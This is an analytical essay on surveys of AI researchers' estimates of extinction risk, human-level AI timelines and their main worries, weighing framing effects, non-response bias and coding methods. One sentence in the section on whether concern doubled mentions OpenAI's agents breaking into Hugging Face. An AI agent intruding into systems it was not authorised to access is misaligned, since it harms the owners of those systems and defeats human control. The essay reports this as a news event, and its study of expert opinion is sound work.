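AI Impacts has asked about disaster in two ways. The older question dates from 2016 and is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and say how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, gives the median answers as 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5%, from best to worst. (Medians of separate answers needn't add up to 100.)

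The newer questions ask about extinction directly. They all begin "What probability do you put on" and describe the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what comes between, or at the end:

- The general question has "future AI advances causing".
- The loss-of-control question has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing".
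- The 100-year question is the general question with "within the next 100 years" added.

AI Impacts introduced the general and loss-of-control questions in 2022 and the 100-year question in 2023. Each respondent gets the older question and one of these newer ones, chosen at random. In 2023, the median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median and mean were 10% and 19.4% for loss of control, and 5% and 14.4% for the 100-year question.

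Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI systems gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held much the same opinions. The most likely explanation is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or form of a question. Perhaps disaster is easier to imagine when the question mentions a particular way for it to happen.

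### The four rounds

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round. Respondents answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. The 2024 figures in the table are the ones Portfolio reported.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received invitations | Recent authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | Recent authors at the same two | Recent authors at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR) | Recent authors at the same six |
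| Number invited | 1,634 | About 4,300 | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median for extinction or similar | 5% (older question) | 5% (older and general questions) | 5% (general question) | 10% (general question) |
| Mean | – | 14% (older question) | 16.2% (general question) | 18.3% (general question) |
| Share giving at least 10% | – | 48% (older question) | 38–51%, depending on the question | 51% (three newer questions combined) |
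| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

Two cells are empty because the 2016 paper reports medians for its risk question. Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022, while the 2023 paper's figures imply 2060. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies in 2024, then removed 472 from people it had invited by mistake.

For eight years, the typical published researcher who answered gave about a 5 or 10% chance that AI would end humanity or permanently disempower it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim, common before these surveys, that nobody who works on AI worries about these outcomes. But few researchers thought disaster was almost certain.

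Answers also varied widely around the medians. In the chart of the 2024 answers reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. About three quarters put the chance at 1% or higher, so most agreed that there is some danger but disagreed, by a very large factor, about its size. Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is therefore too strong.

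Many researchers are also both hopeful and afraid. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Dividing AI researchers into "doomers" and optimists therefore leaves out much of what they think.

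### When they expect human-level machines

In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. By the end of 2024 that horizon had fallen to 18 years. The largest drop, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner in that period, but their median answer to the general risk question didn't change. This is a little surprising, because less time before HLMI means less time to learn how to control it.

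The dates are less precise than they look. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the organisers ask about timing in two ways. Some respondents give the years by which they think HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90% chance of existing. Others estimate the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, and their answers tend to imply later dates. The organisers fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047. The average would also be 50% if half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, even though none of them would think the chance was 50%.

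In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalyses the 2023 data and recommends showing the range covered by the middle half of respondents, so that readers can see the disagreement. He also combines the HLMI answers with the very different dates respondents gave for a second question about automation.

The second question asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. In 2023 the respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116, 69 years after HLMI. In 2024 they gave it a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years after HLMI. Both gaps should be much smaller, because an occupation is made of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job.

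thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that researchers may expect people to keep at least one job for themselves by barring machines from it. That would make sense of the gap, but the questions tell respondents to think about what is feasible and not about what society will adopt. Another possible cause is that people asked about occupations first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon or AI researcher, and have to name one that they expect to be among the last to go. This may remind them of how much human work is hard to automate. The organisers themselves say that they don't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

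The gap matters because the general risk question doesn't specify a date. A researcher who pictures HLMI in 2042 is judging a danger that could arrive during her career, but if she pictures full automation in 2098, she is judging one that her grandchildren would face. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of the two timing questions, so the same researcher could have given either kind of date.

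Some researchers now think one form of human-level AI already exists. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of the 103 respondents said artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. HLMI is a much stricter standard, since it requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The poll is not evidence that the ESPAI date has moved from 2042 to the present.

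### Pace, safety research and other worries

AI Impacts also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 38% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower progress. In December 2024, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the current speed. The total for slower progress hardly changed, but the share who wanted *much* slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

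There is far more agreement about safety research. In 2016, 47% of respondents thought that society should prioritise it more than it did. The figure was 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a separate survey in 2019 already found 68%, so most of the increase probably came well before ChatGPT. That survey defined safety broadly, as work that makes AI systems more robust, easier to trust and more likely to do what their operators want. ESPAI's description covers long-term existential risk, but also work such as making systems easier for people to understand. A researcher who thinks extinction is absurd could therefore still want more safety research under either description.

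Answers about the alignment problem changed in the same direction. In 2016 respondents read an excerpt from Stuart Russell, who argued that a highly capable system given a badly chosen goal may pursue it in ways its makers would hate. That year 39% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, compared with just over half in 2023. The 2016 respondents were less convinced by I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Half of them put the chance that the argument was broadly correct at 40% or lower, and only 29% put it above 60%.

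Some other scenarios have always worried more respondents than extinction has. In 2024 AI Impacts asked how much concern various developments over the next 30 years deserved. According to Portfolio, 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information such as deepfakes, and 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72% chose them for dangerous groups getting hold of tools such as engineered viruses, for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and for rising inequality. Fewer, 46%, chose them for powerful AI with badly set goals, but that is still nearly half of respondents in a field that mostly works on making AI more capable.

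### Did concern double between 2023 and 2024?

The median on the general question rose from 5% to 10% in a little over a year, which doesn't necessarily mean that concern doubled. People usually answer such questions with round numbers such as 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50%, and rarely with 7 or 8%. The median therefore stays at 5% until half the respondents say 10% or more, then jumps to 10%.

In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three newer questions gave at least 10%, and the combined median was 10%, according to SMARTmania. If some 15 of those roughly 760 people had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been about 5% and would not have doubled.

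The mean is a better test because it moves gradually. On the general question, it rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. For the three newer questions combined, it rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. That increase is small but probably not due to chance. A rough calculation from the number of respondents and the spread of their answers suggests that chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in fifty, assuming that AI Impacts divided the three questions among respondents in the same proportions both times.

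A change in who replied is harder to rule out. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and a fairly small difference in willingness to answer could have moved the median. Suppose that 46% of all the researchers invited in 2024 would have answered 10% or higher. If 11.1% of them replied, and only 9.1% of the other researchers did, the overall response rate would be 10% and the share among respondents would be 51%. That would put the median at 10% or higher without anyone having changed their mind.

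The sample differed in other ways too. It came from the same six venues, but from people who had published there in a more recent year, and the field was growing quickly. AI Impacts removed almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people who should not have been invited. The sample probably included too few staff from frontier companies, and it isn't clear whether including more would have raised or lowered the figures.

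Respondents in 2024 also expected HLMI sooner, and more of them wanted much slower progress, which is consistent with a real increase in concern. But these answers came from the same 1,580 people, so a change in who replied could have produced all of them. The evidence favours a slight rise in concern over no rise, but gives little support to the idea that concern doubled.

The 2024 ESPAI answers are now old. Respondents gave them 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and 21 months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. In the Cybernews poll, which came after these events, 48.5% of respondents expected AI to have a fairly good or very good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. These figures can't be compared directly with ESPAI's, because Cybernews asked respondents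 to choose one outcome, while AI Impacts asked its respondents to spread their probability over several. The Cybernews poll also had only 103 respondents, too few to detect anything but a large change.

### Who replies and who doesn't

Critics doubt even the older figure of 5%. Most of the people AI Impacts writes to never answer, which skews the results if their opinions differ from those of the people who do. A reader called lilly raised this problem, known as non-response bias, in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). Many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, lilly wrote, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently.

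Grace first replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that 15% is a normal response rate. A review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but one sent to more than 20,000 people would be expected to get only around 10%, and the University College London survey of AI researchers got 4%. This is a fair defence of the organisers' diligence, but it doesn't show that the answers are unbiased, because a sample can be skewed even when the response rate is normal.

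Her second argument is that few people could have known the survey covered risk when they decided whether to take it. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", offered people about $50 each and didn't mention risk. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them had probably left before that page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If questions about extinction disgusted large numbers of researchers, more of them should have quit when they saw one.

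The most persuasive evidence that campaigners didn't raise the survey's estimates of extinction risk comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who chose "very little" or "a little" had at most discussed the subject a few times. In 2023, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote their views on it.

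Some bias is still possible, because among people who have hardly considered the matter, those with a vaguely gloomy view of technology might be a bit more willing to fill in a form about the future. The 5% is also less impressive because many respondents gave a number with little prior thought. Grace notes that those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so further thought doesn't seem to remove the worry. But the comparison can't show how thinking about the question affects a typical researcher, because people who find an idea silly don't usually spend years thinking about it.

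Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably overrepresented. A handful of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and that group should include nearly all the safety specialists. Even if they had all given high answers, removing them would shift the median only to what is now about the 45th percentile, where the answer in 2023 was still 5%.

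Some researchers also decline because they dislike the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined give their reasons. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as the results being used to argue for slowing AI down. From this sample Grace guesses that such motives might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. If it is, and if all of these people would have answered 0% and the other non-respondents resemble those who replied, the true 2023 median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which is still 5%. The same correction would undo the 2024 rise in the median, because 49% of that year's respondents answered below 10%.

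Some of the known biases point the other way. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were only about a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have mattered much. People who did their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and they gave higher risk figures and earlier dates for HLMI. A sample that included them in proportion might therefore have been slightly more worried.

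If ESPAI had mainly attracted people who were drawn to the topic, its median would probably have been well above 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience that came to hear about the subject at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI's general one. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60% and their mean was 50.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the wording differed a little, not everyone in the audience was an AI researcher, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

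### How many people answered the extinction questions

AI Impacts shows most of its questions to random groups of between 5 and 50% of respondents, so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. This is why the results tables show few answers to the questions about extinction. In 2023, for example, only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year extinction question, and the other three quarters never saw it. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. For the most-skipped one, about when machines will be able to do the job of an AI researcher, the figure was 90%.

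This criticism rests on a misunderstanding, because nearly everyone answered the older question about long-run outcomes and one of the three newer questions. Assigning the newer questions at random makes each group smaller, which adds some noise, but it doesn't bias the answers toward more or less worry. Without random assignment, we couldn't tell that the loss-of-control wording produces higher answers.

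### Leading questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections after the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already believed in existential risk. He particularly objected to being told to assume that HLMI would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts.

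That complaint is reasonable for the older question, where respondents estimate the chance of disaster *if* HLMI arrives. It doesn't apply to the general question, where someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0%. The two questions had the same median in 2022 and 2023, so the assumption that HLMI arrives doesn't explain the 5%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the organisers had invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Vague questions do make the answers harder to interpret. But there is little reason to think that more specific questions would have produced lower estimates, because the median answer to the one question that names a cause, loss of control, was twice as high as for the others.

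Asking about extinction may also suggest the idea to respondents. Grace answers that half of them had already considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. She told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether researchers think existential risk is a concern. Her case is strongest against the old assumption that nobody in the field takes existential risk seriously, since only a survey that asks about it could test that.

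Grace also concedes that because the newer questions combine extinction with permanent loss of power, nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Several commented on disasters other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. Headlines that give the figure as the chance that AI will kill everyone therefore overstate the survey's results.

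Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences when it expanded its list of venues from two to six. She ignored her own invitation to the survey, as she generally does when strangers email her with extra work. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior, get fewer emails and are more eager to be heard. Her reason for not replying was unrelated to her opinion of AI risk, and if the same is true of most non-respondents, their absence does little to distort the median. Adding ethics conferences would probably have brought in more people who are worried about AI, but chiefly about discrimination, privacy and other present harms.

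### The sponsor's interests

AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other supporters of effective altruism. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher quoted by Scientific American, said some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's influence over the field's priorities. Funders who already believe AI is dangerous might prefer a survey that finds researchers agree with them.

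Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, to raise the response rate and so reduce bias. She argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some on purpose. In 2022 she sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its pessimism about AI. The response rates were similar, at 8 to 9% before reminders, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

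These replies are a good answer to the suspicion that AI Impacts skews its results on purpose. They are weaker against the milder charge that an organisation worried about extinction will choose to ask about extinction, and that journalists will then report those answers and ignore the rest. In the same survey, far more respondents thought misinformation and inequality deserved serious concern than thought extinction did. A reader who has seen only the extinction headlines will have a distorted picture of the field, even if every number in them is right.

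### Whether 5% means 5%

People aren't used to putting numbers on very unlikely events. Someone who thinks extinction is barely conceivable might write 5% to mean "not impossible", when one in a million would be closer to what they believe. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. They showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower than people who answered the usual way.

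Grace replies that a person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10, 25 or 50%, and she finds it hard to believe that they all meant something tiny, or that many researchers hold high estimates and many hold tiny ones but few hold estimates around 5%. As far as she knows, the effect that Karger and colleagues found has appeared only once. She also argues that if thinking about rare events cut people's estimates so sharply, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give much lower numbers than the rest, but they don't.

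Her points about the high answers are convincing. In 2024 a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more, and people don't write 25% when they mean one in a million. The 5% answers are less reliable, because 5% is a common way of saying "unlikely" and respondents may not have calculated it. The examples Karger and colleagues used could equally have pushed people towards numbers that were too low, since someone who has just read about lightning is likely to think of extinction as a freak accident too.

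If some respondents did use 5% loosely, the median is less reliable, but the share of respondents who gave much higher figures is not affected. Grace herself says that the forecasts are rough estimates and probably not very reliable, and that researchers' answers vary too much for most of them to be accurate. AI Impacts could have recorded these guesses fairly even if they deserve no weight as predictions.

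## Why do so few researchers name extinction as their main worry?

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and only about 3% named existential risk. Five months later, the median answer to ESPAI's general question about the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 10%. Both figures can be right, because a researcher can think such an outcome has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

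### Who answered

The University College London team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran in English only from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team did not pay respondents, and published the results in March 2026. Of the respondents in the final analysis, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 71% had PhDs. A quarter of those who gave a country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

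O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 people). Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, completed it. The team kept completed surveys only from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which left 4,260, or 4.3%. The 4.3% rate is the fairest one to set beside the results, because the results describe only those 4,260 people. On the question about their main worry, 3,718 people wrote an answer, or 3.7% of those invited.

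People who answer an unpaid survey from a centre for responsible innovation may care more than most about AI's effects on society, which would raise the share who name such effects as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection among their respondents. If critics discount ESPAI because people interested in extinction might have been keener to answer it, they should discount this survey similarly.

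Most respondents were hopeful about AI. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were at least as great as the risks. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the public in 2023, the corresponding shares were 28% and 57%. The 87% overstates the share of optimists because it includes people who thought the two were about equal. Optimists can also worry about extinction, as ESPAI's 2023 round showed.

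### How the team sorted the answers

To calculate percentages, the team sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, called codes. They first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes. The team discussed and refined these into a final list of 51, then coded all the answers by hand, giving some two or three codes. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers as the main coder, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

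The most common codes were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk wasn't in the top ten. But several other codes cover worries that are close to it:

| Code | Share of answers | An example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People rely on AI for important decisions without knowing if it is aligned with their interests |
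| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humans die out |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI is the most interesting worry |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is coming and we aren't ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People lose power as AI systems become more capable |

Between 4% and 12% of respondents worry most about advanced AI getting out of hand. The figure is uncertain because one answer could receive several codes. For example, "we won't solve alignment and it will kill us" could have received both of the first two codes in the table. The published shares for all the codes add up to about 137%, so there must be many such overlaps. The combined share for the table's five codes would be 12% if nobody received more than one of them, and 4% if the overlap was as large as possible. Only a recount of the individual answers could give the exact figure.

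O'Donovan and colleagues did report a combined share for another group of codes. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The separate shares for those four codes add up to 26.8%, so the overlap was small. If the overlap was also small among the codes in the table, their combined share would be nearer 12% than 4%, though people who mention alignment may be especially likely to mention extinction too.

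This survey also codes permanent and severe disempowerment separately from extinction, whereas ESPAI's extinction questions include both. The 3.4% might therefore leave out someone whose main fear was that people would lose all power to AI systems, even though AI Impacts would treat that outcome as existential.

Misuse can also be catastrophic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders which risk worries them most, almost all name an engineered pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. Someone coding survey responses could reasonably put such an answer under malicious use, existential risk or both. Karanam notes that few of the respondents who wrote about misuse described a specific case, so we can't tell how many were thinking of pandemics rather than spam.

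No single worry dominated the answers, partly because the team divided them into narrow categories. It counted misinformation, manipulation, fraud and malicious use separately. If it had used one broad category for people using AI to do harm, that worry would have been by far the most common.

### Why 3% and 10% can both be true

A researcher can give a high probability to several dangers but can rank only one as the main worry. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of those who answered an extinction question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. If 100 researchers answered both surveys in line with the published results, about 51 would give at least a 10% chance, and about three would name existential risk as their main worry. Even if all three were among the 51, about 48 would give at least a 10% chance and name a different main worry.

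The University College London survey shows that people can be concerned about a harm without naming it as their main worry. When respondents could tick as many possible harms from AI as they liked, 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of people's data without consent and 59% cybercrime, according to Tech Brew (2025). Only 8.8% named misinformation when they had to choose one worry, but that does not mean the other 91% were unconcerned about it. Karanam's article makes this mistake about extinction when its subtitle answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

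Still, a researcher who firmly believed that AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity within her lifetime would probably mention it when asked for her main worry. Only 3% did, so most of those who give 10% probably think the danger is far off, rarely think about it, or haven't considered the number very carefully. Their estimate probably affects what they work on or campaign for much less than the same estimate affects what Neel Nanda does.

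O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions for a related reason. They think treating researchers as forecasters hides the researchers' uncertainty and how differently they think about risk. A poll by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, reported in November 2026 by Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, partly supports them. The newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave figures between 60% and 80%, while others thought the risk was low. Still others said nobody knew enough to give an estimate, and a median either leaves such people out or includes numbers they don't believe in.

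But this is a reason to ask researchers both what worries them most and how likely they think extinction is. Without the second question, nobody could distinguish a researcher who considers extinction impossible from one who considers it her second-greatest worry.

### Surveys that asked both kinds of question

The Cybernews poll of 1 to 9 October 2026 comes closest to testing this on the same people. It was conducted online among people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But when asked to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years, only 20.4% picked misaligned AI, Playtech reports, while 37.9% picked misuse by people and 28.2% picked effects on the structure of society, such as concentrated power and weakened institutions.

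These answers are compatible too. The first question covered the rest of the century, and the second covered only ten years. The misuse option also included biological weapons, so someone who expected a catastrophe from an engineered virus would have chosen it.

The 20.4% is much higher than the shares for existential risk and alignment in the University College London survey, but this doesn't show that fear of misaligned AI has grown. Cybernews offered only a few broad options, so respondents had few alternatives to misalignment. It also listed misalignment by name, whereas the London respondents had to think of it themselves. The 20.4% represents only 21 of 103 people, and even if the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. The poll can show that researchers who see a substantial chance of catastrophe often name another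 risk as the greatest.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts both to estimate probabilities and to choose their main concerns, in a Delphi study released in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

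For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming companies and governments took no extra precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With cost-effective precautions, the average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% and the average for misalignment fell to 9%, but no average fell below 5%. That minimum may partly reflect the format, since people who have to divide points among five levels often give each level a few.

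About a quarter of the experts put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three concerns. This was the most common choice, but it was only about twice the 12.5% that random picks would have given each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity, perhaps partly because different people judged the two. Everyone could choose any risk as a concern, but experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas, with between 34 and 163 people rating each risk.

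The panel is a poor guide to the opinions of ordinary machine-learning researchers. To qualify, experts needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that these people may be more worried than other experts. Their study is better evidence about which risks specialists consider worse than others.

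### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world the way electricity and the internet did. On this view, its effects spread over decades as people and institutions adapt, and people can stay in control throughout.

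Much in the survey fits this description. The most common worries are about what people do with AI, and one respondent specifically said they were not worried about a superintelligence going rogue. A researcher in 2024 could reasonably see the AI systems of the time as tools that made mistakes and that people misused.

Other answers fit poorly with the idea that researchers see AI as another internet. Among respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. AGI would be an unusual technology, so people who think it is certain to arrive may not see AI that way. But the survey didn't define AGI or give a date, so some of those who agreed may have meant something modest or very distant. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't, who were much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%).

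People can worry about a technology's misuse without considering the technology normal. Most people who fear nuclear weapons fear what governments and terrorists would do with them, but they don't think of the weapons as ordinary. O'Donovan and colleagues inferred researchers' view of AI from what the researchers worried about. Asking them directly how AI compares with earlier technologies would have given better evidence. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that in mid-2024, researchers who named a main worry mostly named harms that didn't require superintelligence.

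A survey the AAAI published in 2025 may help explain how researchers could expect AGI and still worry about other things. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone with that view can believe AGI will come one day and see little danger in today's systems. By October 2026, after two more years of rapid progress, 52.4% of the Cybernews respondents still thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

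The AAAI survey also found that 77% of respondents would put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. It is hard to infer their views on extinction from this, because a researcher who was terrified of AGI and one who thought it was a silly goal would both give that answer. O'Donovan and colleagues, who report both results, don't mention any question in the survey about how likely a catastrophe is.

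### Hope and fear in the same person

Surveys that ask researchers to weigh risks against benefits tend to make them look optimistic. Colleen McClain and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. The survey is useful for comparing experts with the public but is little help in measuring concern about extinction, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance could still expect the most likely effect of AI to be positive.

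Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard tried to avoid this problem in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025). They surveyed 2,352 scientists who had published on AI, with a response rate of 8%, and measured perceived risks and benefits separately. They then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent and 4.4% positive.

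This is a useful correction to the 87% in the University College London survey. If many researchers see both large risks and large benefits, a question about the balance between them will make these people look untroubled. But Bao and her co-authors studied AI's effects on society in general. Someone could be in the ambivalent group because they worry about unemployment and surveillance, without ever having thought about extinction.

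### When everything is important

Rating questions have a different weakness. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues invited 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML to take a survey in September and October 2019, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it. Each respondent saw five of 13 issues and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

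Almost every issue averaged about 2.5, with the clear exception of competition between the United States and China, at 1.8. The top five included bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars and failures of critical AI systems. When respondents can call every issue important, most do, so the ratings hardly show which they would put first. Extinction wasn't on the list, and the closest item was probably "value alignment", which the team described as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The researchers rated it as less important than the American public did.

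Zhang and colleagues also asked how researchers would act on a worry, which few of the other surveys did. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Fewer would probably follow through, since a survey answer doesn't commit them to anything. Still, the answers suggest that in 2019 many researchers had strong ethical concerns about their field that had nothing to do with extinction. The results may represent academics better than company staff, because people in universities were more likely to respond.

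### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers can also be wrong about one another's views. Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues tested this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and 480 people took part. Of these, 327 had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years. The team estimated that they made up about 5% of all researchers who had published that often.

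In this group, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Although these researchers answered two years earlier, their figure is far higher than 3% because they could agree without ranking this danger above any other. But one researcher might call a 1% chance "plausible" and another only a chance above 20%, so the 36% can't be converted into a median probability like ESPAI's.

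The team also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer. On average they expected 47% of the field to agree that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many colleagues thought ideas from linguistics were important. A likely reason is that the people who believed in scaling were prominent and had impressive results, so their opinion seemed more common than it was.

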